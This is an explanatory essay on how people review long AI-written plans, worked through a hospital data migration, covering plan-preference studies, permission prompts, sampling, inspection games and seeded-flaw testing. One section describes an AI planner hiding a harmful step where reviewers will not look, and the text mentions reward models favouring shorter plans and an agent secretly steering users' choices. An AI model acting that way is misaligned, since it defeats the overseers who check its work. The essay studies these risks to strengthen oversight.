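People might find it easier to compare two plans than to judge one alone. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 126 people and 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants chose the plan they expected to help them more, then followed one of the two, picked at random, with a calculator or a search engine. The researchers recorded 4,388 attempts and judged which plan had helped more by accuracy and speed, adjusted for each person's skill.

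The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% by chance. People also did about as well with the plan they themselves had rejected as with the one they had preferred. The researchers tried predicting helpfulness from the judgements of AI models and from how well an AI agent did with each plan, but no method reached 63% accuracy.

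These results probably understate people's ability somewhat. Each plan was attempted only about seven times, so the measure of helpfulness is uncertain, which pulls the accuracy of any prediction towards 50%. Most of the plans were also valid, and the participants carried them out themselves, so they were often choosing the more convenient of two workable plans, which is a different task from finding a flaw.

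But a few of the plans did have flaws. For one maths question, every participant preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. For one trivia question, most people chose a plan that asked for the answer in a single search, which sent one user to an irrelevant page. The plan that split the search in two worked every time. The weakness of the single-search plan showed only when somebody tried it. Similarly, the hospital group may discover only during a test load that the old system can't export records in the format the plan requires.

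Participants in a study by Balepur and colleagues tended to prefer plans with fewer steps, and in trivia they also preferred plans that reused words from the question. Shorter plans did help with trivia, but none of the five surface features the researchers measured predicted which maths plan would help.

### When preference becomes a training signal

Developers often train language models on this kind of judgement. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The reward model then scores new answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The six reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested matched people's preferences 53% to 67% of the time, but picked the more helpful plan only 51% to 60% of the time.

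People's preferences between maths plans are a weak training signal, and some of their errors are systematic. In 100 comparisons, they would reward the more helpful plan 52 times and the less helpful one 48 times. If the errors cancelled out, this would still push the planner slightly towards better plans. But if people consistently favour plans with fewer steps, training can make plans shorter much faster than it makes them better. For the hospital group, such a planner might learn to reduce two hundred laboratory steps to "Migrate the laboratory data".

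Approval has the same weakness when it is used as a training reward. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* trusted sound and flawed plans equally. If reviewers also approved both equally often, training would not discourage flaws, but it would still reward anything else that made people more likely to approve a plan.

Balepur and colleagues recommend training models on what happens when people use a plan, because people's preferences before use predict so little of it. MONA instead ignores later results and relies on an overseer to judge in advance whether an action will be useful. On this evidence, people find that difficult even with a short plan for a maths question. Training on results avoids this difficulty but brings back the risk of reward hacking.

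### Making reviewers think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people and makes them reason about a decision before they can continue. One example is requiring doctors to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts of this kind on AI plans for writing tasks.

The 214 participants each completed five tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, they saw a plan by the AI model GPT-4o and a draft based on that plan. The warm-up plan had four steps and the others had six. Of the five plans, the researchers put a wrong step in one, left a step out of another, and added irrelevant steps to a third. Each flaw carried over into the draft.

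After a first look, participants did one of four things:

- In the *assumptions* group, they selected a step and identified what the AI had assumed when it wrote that step, either from a list of options or in their own words.
- In the *what-if* group, they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both prompts, with assumptions first.
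- The control group simply clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether it identified the planted flaw or correctly reported none.

The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often, and the difference between them was statistically significant. But the assumptions group did not do significantly better than the control group. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the assumptions prompt works better than the what-if prompt, but weak evidence that it works better than no prompt.

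In a second analysis, Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the results for differences between participants and tasks, and the order of the four conditions reversed. The estimated accuracy was 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if prompt. The order of the tasks also reversed, with participants judging flawed work correctly more often than sound work. The statistical model may have estimated the rate of wrong answers instead of right ones, which would explain both reversals. If so, the second analysis agrees with the first. Otherwise, the prompt that the researchers recommend may have made people less accurate.

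The prompts did not significantly change the overall mental effort participants reported, although people found the assumptions prompt alone less demanding than answering both prompts. They rated the combination as the most helpful, but it didn't lead to significantly better judgements than no prompt. As with Waypoint, people's opinions of the tool didn't reliably reflect how much it helped them.

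The what-if result weakens the case for having reviewers trace what happens when a step fails. But the prompt may have been too loose, since participants only had to imagine a failure, and several used it to re-examine the plan's general logic. Perspective-based reading demands more of reviewers, who have to produce something, such as a test.

The assumptions prompt could help the hospital's reviewer if it appeared beside "copy the allergy lists" and led them to ask how the new system will recognise each patient. In the experiment, though, GPT-4o wrote the list of options, so the list could omit any assumption the planner had missed, as can also happen in a Waypoint plan.

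### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Coding agents also ask for permission to run individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

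Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, however long the session had lasted.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of the 116 it missed, perhaps because those 116 looked more innocent to everyone.

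These testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the code wasn't theirs, mistakes had no consequences for them, and they were paid to finish a task. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was announcing a product that replaces these requests. And a high block rate is informative only alongside the number of safe commands the classifier blocks, because a program that blocked everything would score 100%.

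Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

The testers judged single commands, so the 13.6% is not a detection rate for plans. The decline during a session may be more relevant to the hospital's reviewer, who at a minute per step would reach the fiftieth step within the first hour.

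### Automation bias and rare flaws

Two well-studied effects may help explain these results. One is automation bias, which the EU AI Act requires overseers to be aware of. People with this bias miss problems that a machine doesn't flag, or follow its advice despite good evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring the aircraft's systems than participants with no aid. They overlooked events that the aid didn't announce, and followed its wrong advice even when instruments that were always correct contradicted it.

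The hospital's reviewer could make the first kind of error by checking every risk on the planner's list and never thinking about patient numbers, which aren't on it. They could make the second by accepting the statement "new laboratory feed tested" when the attached test log is empty.

The recent experiments don't show how much of people's trust comes from the plans being written by AI. None of them compared AI plans with the same plans attributed to a human, so participants may trust any tidy document. Relying on a machine can also be sensible. If nearly all of an agent's commands are harmless and easy to undo, studying each one carefully could take more effort than avoiding the occasional mistake is worth.

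People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything also tend to stop looking sooner.

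Some of these misses may have come from pressing the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, because they often noticed a target just after doing so. Later experiments with more realistic images still found an effect even when people could make corrections. The hospital's reviewer can reread a step, but may not be able to withdraw an approval once work has started.

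Searching a picture for a hammer is very different from reading a plan, so these percentages don't carry over. If the general effect does carry over, experiments on AI plans probably overestimate what reviewers catch in practice, because so many of their plans had flaws. Half the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* had a fault, as did three of the five that Ghosh and colleagues used. If a planner gets 99.9% of steps right, a reviewer who reads 480 random steps in a day has a 62% chance of seeing no flawed step, and by the afternoon they have good reason to expect the next step to be fine.

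The testers who approved dangerous commands were in a similar position, since the requests they had seen before the planted one were presumably routine. They may have refused less often because they were tired, because they had learned to expect safe commands, or both. Felder and colleagues cite a long-term study of code review that found a similar pattern. People who repeatedly reviewed changes written by agents approved more of them and left fewer comments.

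Planted flaws could reduce the rarity effect as well as measure it. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short periods with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. Before the real plan, the hospital group could give its reviewer a practice section with ten planted flaws, then show them which ones they missed.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

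Organisations rarely know which plans were flawed, so they often look at reviewers' approval rates. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans they see, and presents this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than permission requests.

That is plausible because plans appear less often than permission requests, and a user who has chosen plan mode has asked to see a plan. But the 39% may include many plans that people sent back for a small change, since users choose to keep planning whether they only want another test or think the whole approach is dangerous.

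People can reject many versions of a plan without refusing any plan outright. In the Waypoint study, 16 participants sent back 21 of 37 versions (57%) for revision with each tool, but every session ended with an accepted plan. If Claude Code users likewise revised every plan until they approved it, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 164 versions for every 100 approved plans.

The 39% figure also doesn't measure whether people reject the right plans. Users could reach the same figure by sending plans back over their wording or over serious flaws. To distinguish these cases, Anthropic would need to plant flaws in some plans, as it did with commands, and compare how often users reject flawed and sound ones.

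The software company Atlassian reports a much higher approval rate for plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a tool that Atlassian's engineers used on 663 real tasks. They used it over two months, according to Atlassian's *Introducing HULA*. HULA finds the files that need changing and proposes what to change in each. Engineers can edit this plan or ask for another, and HULA writes the code once they approve a plan. HULA produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of them, or 82%.

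HULA's rate counts tasks, so a plan that an Atlassian engineer rewrote three times and then accepted is one approval. The Claude Code figure appears to count each plan that a user sees. The same behaviour could therefore produce both numbers, so the difference doesn't show that Atlassian's engineers were less critical than Claude Code users.

Other results suggest that many of the approved plans were weak. HULA generated code changes for 376 tasks. Engineers submitted 95 of these changes for review by colleagues, and 56 (13% of the approved plans) became part of Atlassian's software. Only 41% of the engineers who answered a survey agreed that the plans matched the task accurately. In an earlier test without human help, HULA identified on average 30% of the files that needed changing in completed Atlassian tasks, compared with 86% on a public benchmark.

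Much of this loss may have come after planning, since a good plan can still lead to bad code. An engineer could also copy useful parts of the code without submitting the change through HULA. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues consider the approval rate a success. Engineers risked little by approving a doubtful plan, because they could look at the code a few minutes later and throw it away. For the same reason, some of the developers whom Felder and colleagues interviewed accepted plans they didn't fully understand.

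A recorded approval may not show that a person read anything. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines approvals of code changes at a financial technology startup. One engineer there had AI agents read the code line by line and run the tests, then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve the change. The code platform recorded only the approval. This may be a sensible way to work, but someone reading the record would assume the engineer had read the code. The hospital group would learn more from an approval that listed which steps the reviewer read, which they left to a program, and which nobody examined.

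### From six steps to 4,000

These studies used plans of a few steps or, at most, a few pages. Ghosh and colleagues used plans with six steps, and the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* came from tasks with somewhat more than ten steps, including sub-steps. Evidence from ordinary work is similarly limited, because Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers working on important company software usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks, which one participant said took from "a few dozen seconds to a minute". Applying these findings to a plan with thousands of steps is extrapolation.

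The hospital's reviewer might do better than the participants. The reviewer knows how hospitals work, will have to live with the result, and can call the laboratory. Most participants in the experiments on everyday tasks and writing were members of the public recruited online, who had little to lose. A plan that could harm patients will probably also get more attention than a plan for setting a weekday alarm.

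But the participants could read everything. *Plan-Then-Execute* estimated that the whole session would take about half an hour, or at most five minutes per task. For a plan of a dozen steps, that is roughly 25 seconds per step. The hospital's reviewer has eight hours for 4,000 steps, or 7.2 seconds per step.

A long plan can also contain conflicts between steps that are far apart. A six-step plan has only 15 pairs of steps, and a careful reader can compare them all in a few minutes. Experiments with plans that short therefore can't show how often a reader would notice a conflict between a step on page 30 of the hospital plan and one on page 140.

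## Spot-checking: what a sample of steps can show

In an eight-hour day, the reviewer can't compare page 30 of the hospital plan with every other page, but can examine a few hundred steps properly. Checking 300 leaves 96 seconds for each, enough to read the step, ask what it assumes and sometimes look something up. How much the sample reveals about the other 3,700 steps depends mostly on how many flaws the plan has and how the reviewer chose the 300.

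### The chance of finding a flaw

Suppose the reviewer draws the 300 steps at random, so that every step has a 7.5% chance of selection. If 40 of the 4,000 steps are flawed, the chance that the sample misses all of them is

(3,700 / 4,000) × (3,699 / 3,999) × … × (3,661 / 3,961) ≈ 4.4%

The first fraction is the chance that one flawed step is among the 3,700 the reviewer didn't draw. The second is the chance that another flawed step is also among them, given that the first is, and so on for all 40. The sample therefore contains at least one flawed step about 96% of the time. If the plan has a single fatal step, the chance of drawing it is only 7.5%.

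The reviewer also has to notice the flaw. If they notice 57% of the flaws in the steps they examine, the average reported for software inspections, each flaw has a 0.075 × 0.57 = 4.3% chance of being sampled and noticed. The chance of finding at least one of *D* flaws is then about 1 − (1 − 0.043)^D.

| Flawed steps in the plan | Chance that the sample contains one | Chance that the reviewer finds one |
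|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 27% | 16% |
| 20 | 79% | 58% |
| 40 | 96% | 83% |
| 80 | 99.8% | 97% |

Random sampling works well against a planner that is careless throughout, but not against a careful planner with one blind spot. Suppose again that 80% of plans are sound, and that the reviewer approves any plan whose sample shows no flaws. If a flawed plan typically has 40 flawed steps, an approved plan has about a 96% chance of being sound. If it typically has one, that chance is only about 81%. A larger sample doesn't help much with a single flawed step, because the reviewer would have to check 3,800 of the 4,000 steps to have a 95% chance of including it.

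If two particular steps in a 4,000-step plan conflict, the chance that a random sample of 300 steps includes both is (300 / 4,000) × (299 / 3,999), or 0.56%.

The table also assumes that the reviewer's chances of noticing different flaws are independent, which is clearly wrong for the patient numbers. If 1,000 copying steps rely on those numbers being unique, the sample will contain about 75 of those steps, and each will look sensible. A reviewer who doesn't think of the problem at the first copying step probably won't think of it at the seventy-fifth. Instead of spending two hours reading all 75, the reviewer would do better to use that time to try one of them on a copy of real records from two hospitals.

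### What a clean sample rules out

If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 steps, the plan can still contain quite a few flaws. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. If a complication hasn't occurred in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is more than 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths therefore can't rule out a death rate of 3%.

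This *rule of three* reverses the earlier calculation. If a share *p* of the steps is flawed, the probability that a random sample of 300 misses all the flawed steps is about (1 − p)^300. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In the hospital plan, 1% of the steps is 40 steps.

That limit holds only if the reviewer never overlooks a flaw. If the reviewer catches 57% of flaws, reading 300 steps is about as informative as reading 171 perfectly, and the limit rises to 70 flawed steps.

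The rule means only that a plan with 40 or more flawed steps would rarely produce such a clean sample. It does not establish a 95% probability that the plan has fewer than 40, because the number of flaws to expect also depends on the planner's record. If the planner's earlier plans averaged four flawed steps, ruling out 40 or more adds almost nothing to what the reviewer already knew.

The limit on the *rate* hardly depends on the length of the plan, so a clean sample of 300 steps from a 40,000-step plan would also put the limit at about 1%, though 1% of that plan is 400 steps.

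### Batches of goods and plans

Manufacturers have used samples of this kind since the 1920s to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, or *lot*. An inspector draws items at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if the count is within a limit set in advance. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this *acceptance sampling* as a middle way between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing. Its main purpose is to decide whether the lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate the lot's quality.

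The current international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). It is designed to make accepting good lots highly likely and rejecting inferior lots as likely as practicable. To do this, it relies on *switching rules*, under which inspectors tighten inspection if quality deteriorates and may take smaller samples or skip some lots after a run of good ones. The standard is therefore meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process. A customer with two suppliers has to apply it to each separately.

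ISO also lists administrative procedures among the things inspectors can sample this way, and those are more like the steps of a plan than bolts are. But the hospital migration is a single lot, so there is no series in which quality could improve or deteriorate. An organisation that received a similar plan every week from the same AI system could use switching rules. It should probably treat a new version of the model as a new production process and go back to full-sized samples, even if the old version had an excellent record.

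A more basic difference is that the items in a lot don't depend on one another, but the steps in a plan can. A customer who accepts 4,000 bolts usually loses only one bolt if one is bad, while a single bad step in a hospital's 4,000-step plan may ruin everything that depends on it.

Inspectors of manufactured goods don't rely on a sample to catch defects that serious. *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a US military product specification, requires them to check every item for its critical characteristics, those whose failure would probably make the product hazardous to the people who use or maintain it. One such failure is enough to reject the whole lot. The inspectors check only a sample for the other characteristics.

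### Choosing steps by risk

Financial auditors divide their work in much the same way. They care about *material* errors, which are large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. For each account they set a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error it could contain without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, has them individually examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, such as one whose own error could exceed the tolerable misstatement, and lets them sample the rest.

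The hospital's reviewer has no single unit like dollars for measuring errors, but can still decide that some are tolerable, such as a canteen report arriving a day late, and that others aren't, such as a lost allergy record. The reviewer should read in full any step that could do intolerable harm before anyone could reverse it.

Suppose 120 of the 4,000 steps are irreversible. At two minutes each, the reviewer can read them all in four hours and spend the other four on a random 150 of the remaining 3,880. The chance of catching the plan's one fatal flaw then rises from 4.3% to 57% if the flaw is in an irreversible step, and falls from 4.3% to 2.2% if it is anywhere else. Reading all the irreversible steps, which make up 3% of the plan, is the better choice if more than about 4% of fatal flaws occur in them. That seems very likely, since people can often repair a mistake in a reversible step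 before it becomes fatal.

This depends on knowing which steps are irreversible. If the reviewer relies on the planner's labels, a step wrongly marked as reversible gets no special attention. Ordinary software could search the plan for commands that delete, overwrite, send or switch off, whatever their labels. The random part of the sample also checks the labels. If 40 irreversible steps were wrongly marked, there is about an 80% chance that the sample of 150 includes at least one, and a reviewer who finds one has good reason to distrust the other labels. This check requires that every step have some chance of selection, as the PCAOB requires in audit sampling.

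The reviewer can also draw fewer steps and read what each one depends on. If each step depends on three others, drawing 75 steps and reading those they depend on takes as long as reading 300 separate steps. The chance of reading a given step together with one it depends on rises from 0.56% to about 1.9%. The reviewer is also much more likely to read steps that many others depend on. If 40 steps depend on a given step, the reviewer will read it whenever it or any of those 40 is drawn. That gives about a 54% chance of reading it, compared with 7.5% in the plain sample. But the chance of reading a step that nothing depends on falls to 1.9%.

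A reviewer can't trace a dependency that the planner overlooked, but may notice that it's missing. For example, a reviewer who samples the step "switch off the old laboratory feed" and checks what it depends on will find "notify the vendor" but nothing about the new feed.

A reviewer can't find missing steps by sampling the plan, or even by reading all of it, so the sample has to come from another source. Auditors face the same problem with unrecorded sales, which they can't discover by sampling recorded ones. The PCAOB suggests sampling shipping documents instead and checking whether each shipment appears in the accounts as a sale. The hospital's reviewer could use network records to sample 20 of the systems that exchange data with the old patient system, then look for each one in the plan's 4,000 steps. If the pharmacy's dispensing robot is on the network but missing from the plan, this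 check could reveal the omission.

When the reviewer finds a flaw, correcting that step isn't enough. Auditors project the errors they find in a sample onto everything they sampled from. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who checks every twentieth item and finds overstatements of $3,000 projects $60,000 for the account. Similarly, one flaw in 300 random steps suggests about 13 in the whole plan, though an estimate based on a single flaw is very rough. The PCAOB also has auditors consider the nature and cause of an error. A typing mistake probably affects only one step, but a step based on a misunderstanding of how the laboratory numbers its samples suggests that every laboratory step needs another look.

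### If the planner can guess which steps the reviewer will read

All these probabilities assume that flaws are no more common in the steps nobody reads. That assumption can fail if the planner can predict which steps the reviewer will read. An AI system that wanted to hide a harmful step would put it among the steps the reviewer would skip. Flaws could also become more common in those steps without any intention to hide them. If a reviewer always reads the first 300 steps, and developers train the planner on that reviewer's approvals, training will reward care only in those 300 steps.

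Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*. In the simplest one, a planner can put one flaw in any of *n* places, and it would do the same harm in each. An inspector can check *k* of those places and always finds the flaw if it is in one of them.

1. If the inspector draws the *k* places at random, each has a k/n chance of a check. Wherever the planner puts the flaw, the inspector finds it with probability k/n.
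2. No other method guarantees more. Whatever method the inspector uses, the chances of a check across all *n* places add up to *k*, so at least one place has a chance of k/n or less. A planner who knows the method, though not the result of the draw, can put the flaw there.

For the hospital plan, k/n is 300/4,000, or 7.5% as before. A reviewer who notices 57% of flaws has a 4.3% chance of catching the flaw. So if the steps are drawn at random, a hostile planner is no harder to catch than an honest one whose plan has a single flaw. If the planner can predict which steps will be checked, the chance of catching the flaw could fall to zero.

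Flaws in different steps rarely do equal harm. Suppose a flaw in any of 100 steps would do ten units of harm, and a flaw in any of the other 3,900 would do one. If the inspector ignores the difference and draws 300 steps at random, a planner who puts the flaw in a dangerous step can expect to do 10 × 0.925 = 9.25 units of harm. With the same 300 checks, the inspector does best by checking each dangerous step about 91% of the time and each of the others about 5% of the time. The planner can then expect to do only about 0.95 units of harm wherever it puts the flaw. This is close to what the auditors do, which is to read every dangerous step and sample the rest.

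The sample has to be drawn after the plan is final. If the planner learns which 300 steps will be checked while it can still edit the plan, it can correct those and leave the others alone. The hospital group could store a copy of the plan, record its *hash* (a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character), and only then generate the random numbers, using a source the planner can't influence or read in advance.

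After the reviewer sends a plan back, the revised version needs a new sample, and the earlier result still counts. If a plan has 40 flawed steps, the reviewer finds a flaw about 83% of the time. But if the planner resubmits the same plan five times and the reviewer judges each sample on its own, there is about a 62% chance that the reviewer will find no flaw in at least one of them.

With human contractors, even a small chance of detection can deter cheating. If the chance is 7.5%, a contractor can expect to lose by cheating once the penalty is more than about 12 times the gain. It isn't obvious what penalty would deter an AI planner. The nearest equivalent may be for the hospital group to reject the entire plan and stop using the system if it finds one deliberately hidden step. Similarly, the PCAOB ordinarily requires auditors to consider the implications of a fraud more broadly than those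 of an honest error.

### Planting flaws to test the reviewer

The 57% in these calculations comes from other people reviewing other documents. The hospital group can measure its own reviewer's detection rate with planted flaws, also called *seeded flaws*.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a standard measure, based on seeded flaws, for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Each company would plant flaws across all of its AI agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and report the share that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The researchers work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and are concerned that these companies now leave most of the review of agents' work to other AI systems. They estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents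 do.

Planting flaws throughout a plan is a stricter test than planting them only in the steps a reviewer reads. If the hospital group planted flaws throughout the 4,000 steps, a reviewer with a random sample of 300 would find about 4.3% of them, which is the protection the hospital gets. If it planted them only in those 300 steps, the same reviewer would find 57%. That figure measures the reviewer's skill, but a manager who sees it alone could easily mistake it for the hospital's protection.

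Pistillo and colleagues also propose a measure that is closer to the approval of a plan. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run. They would then mix flawed proposals from AI agents in with the real ones and report how many of the flawed ones people override. One reason is a recent trial they cite, in which 86% of the time participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Companies should publish the override rate for sound proposals alongside the rate for flawed ones.

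Other sectors already test reviewers with cases whose answers are known. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them. In AI, Apollo Research has inserted failures into real agent activity to test the automatic reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who check what those automatic reviewers flag.

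They add that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 seeded flaws, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 50% to 70%, but planting 100 believable flaws in the steps that one person reads in a day would be hard. The hospital group would do better to seed a few in every plan and add up the results over time. It must also remove every seeded flaw before execution, which is easiest if a program plants them and keeps a list.

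Seeding can also help estimate how many real flaws remain, as Harlan Mills of IBM suggested for software in 1972. If the reviewer finds 60% of the seeded flaws and six real ones, the six are presumably about 60% of the real flaws in the steps reviewed, which implies ten in total and four unfound. This assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones, but *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites the objection that seeded flaws are much easier to find. If the reviewer notices only 30% of real flaws, the same six imply 20 in total and 14 unfound. Planting copies of mistakes that AI planners have actually made should narrow the gap in difficulty, although only mistakes that somebody eventually found can be copied.

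### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Two reviewers can use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate how many flaws remain, without planting any. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. Software researchers have adapted it to reviews.

Suppose two people separately review the same 300 steps. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second finds about half of all flaws. If 15 is half, the total is 30. In general:

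estimated total = (first reviewer's flaws × second reviewer's flaws) / flaws on both lists = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about five remain in those 300 steps. Both people have to read the same steps. If each drew their own random 300, they would have only about 22 steps in common, far too few to be useful.

The formula fails if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. A corrected version by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. It gives 29.5 here and always produces an answer, though the answer may be of little use. For example, lists of 20 and 15 with no overlap give an estimate of 335.

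A more serious problem is that the method assumes all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the steps contain another 20 flaws that neither reviewer could have recognised, because neither knows how the hospitals number their patients. Their lists would be the same, and the estimate would still be 30 when the true total was 50. The more blind spots the reviewers share, the more the method underestimates the number of flaws.

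Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on eight versions of software specifications whose defects were known. Professional developers at NASA had reviewed them individually, so the researchers could combine their defect lists to simulate every possible team. The estimates were generally too low. None of the methods was accurate enough to use with fewer than four reviewers, but with four or five, the best ones had a median error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute such underestimates to assumptions that software reviews don't fully meet, and they propose a correction based on experience.

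El Emam and Laitenberger were somewhat more optimistic about two reviewers. They simulated reviews of a document with 30 defects under 48 sets of conditions. When all the defects were easy to find and both reviewers had average ability, Chapman's version was typically only 3% too low. When ten of the 30 were very hard to find, it was typically a third too low. But they point out that a team may only need to decide whether to review the document again. If the team has found 20 of the 30 defects and wants to find at least 57%, an estimate of 24 still leads to the right decision. Overall, they found that Chapman's version led to better decisions than never reviewing anything twice.

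For a hospital, an underestimate is the dangerous kind of error, so it would be safer to treat a high estimate as a good reason to send the plan back and a low one as only weak evidence that the plan is sound.

If the hospital group has only one reviewer, it could ask that reviewer what share of the flaws they think they found. A reviewer who found 15 and says 75% is implying a total of 20. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, asked 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom this question after they had reviewed code with a checklist. The median error was zero, which is surprisingly good, but that can still hide large errors in both directions, and the hospital group has only one reviewer's answer. The engineers also reviewed code for a living, whereas people who approve AI plans often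 have much less idea of what they might have missed.

### Proofs that a few random checks can test

A few random checks can expose an error anywhere in one kind of document, a mathematical proof written in a formal language so that a computer can check every line against fixed rules. Computer scientists including Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra showed this in 1992 when they proved the *PCP theorem*, named after "probabilistically checkable proofs". A program can first rewrite any such proof in a longer format. A checker then reads only the characters at a few random positions and accepts or rejects the proof. The number of characters to read doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

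If the original proof is valid, the rewritten one always passes. If no valid proof of the statement exists, anything submitted as a rewritten proof fails each check at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than one in a million. The guarantee covers the statement, not every character of the proof, so the rewritten proof of a correct theorem could contain a wrong symbol and still pass.

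An ordinary proof has no such property, because a spot check is as unlikely to find one false line among 4,000 as it is to find the fatal step in the hospital plan. Rewriting the proof spreads any error over nearly the whole text. For example, suppose someone wants to record ten numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree nine or less takes those values at ten chosen points, so they can record its values at 1,000 points instead. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at nine points at most, so if just one of the original ten numbers is wrong, at least 991 of the 1,000 values will be wrong too. Checking one value at random against the correct one would then find an error at least 99.1% of the time, compared with 10% for the original list. In the full construction, there is no correct copy to compare with, so it also includes tests of whether the recorded values come from such a polynomial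 and whether the numbers behind them form a valid proof.

The hospital plan doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, which are an exact statement to prove and fixed rules for what counts as a valid line. "This migration will not harm a patient" isn't exact, and whether "copy the allergy lists" is a correct step depends on facts about two hospitals' databases that logic alone can't establish. If the planner included the false claim about patient numbers as an axiom, the rewritten proof would pass every check.

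Some properties of the plan do meet the conditions, for example that no step comes before one it depends on. But a computer can check that for all 4,000 steps in well under a second, so there is no reason to sample. Probabilistic checking is useful when the work is too much even for a computer to repeat. For claims that nobody can formalise, AI researchers have proposed debate between AI systems as another way for a short check to expose an error in a long argument.

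The hospital group can still use the idea of making an error anywhere show up in a single check. Besides checking the counts for each copying step, the plan could compare the number of different patients in all the old databases with the number in the new system. One wrongly merged pair anywhere would then change the result. The comparison would have to allow for people treated at two of the hospitals, because the new system is supposed to merge their records.

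## Decomposition: reviewing a plan in parts

Comparing the number of patients before and after the migration could reveal a wrong merge anywhere in the plan, but few of the hospital group's other worries can be checked with a single number. The usual alternative is to divide the plan into parts that someone can understand properly. A *module* is a group of steps that people review as a unit. Its *interface* lists what it needs from other modules and what it guarantees to them. For example, the laboratory module might need every patient to have a number in the new system, and guarantee that blood results will reach the right record within five minutes.

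Suppose the hospital group divides its 4,000 steps into 40 modules of 100. At a minute per step, one module takes 100 minutes to read, so forty people could read the whole plan in a morning. One reviewer would still need 67 hours to read it all, but could let others judge the modules and spend the eight hours checking how the modules fit together. There are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of modules, compared with nearly eight million pairs of steps. Eight hours allows about 37 seconds per pair, and the modules in most pairs will have little to do with each other.

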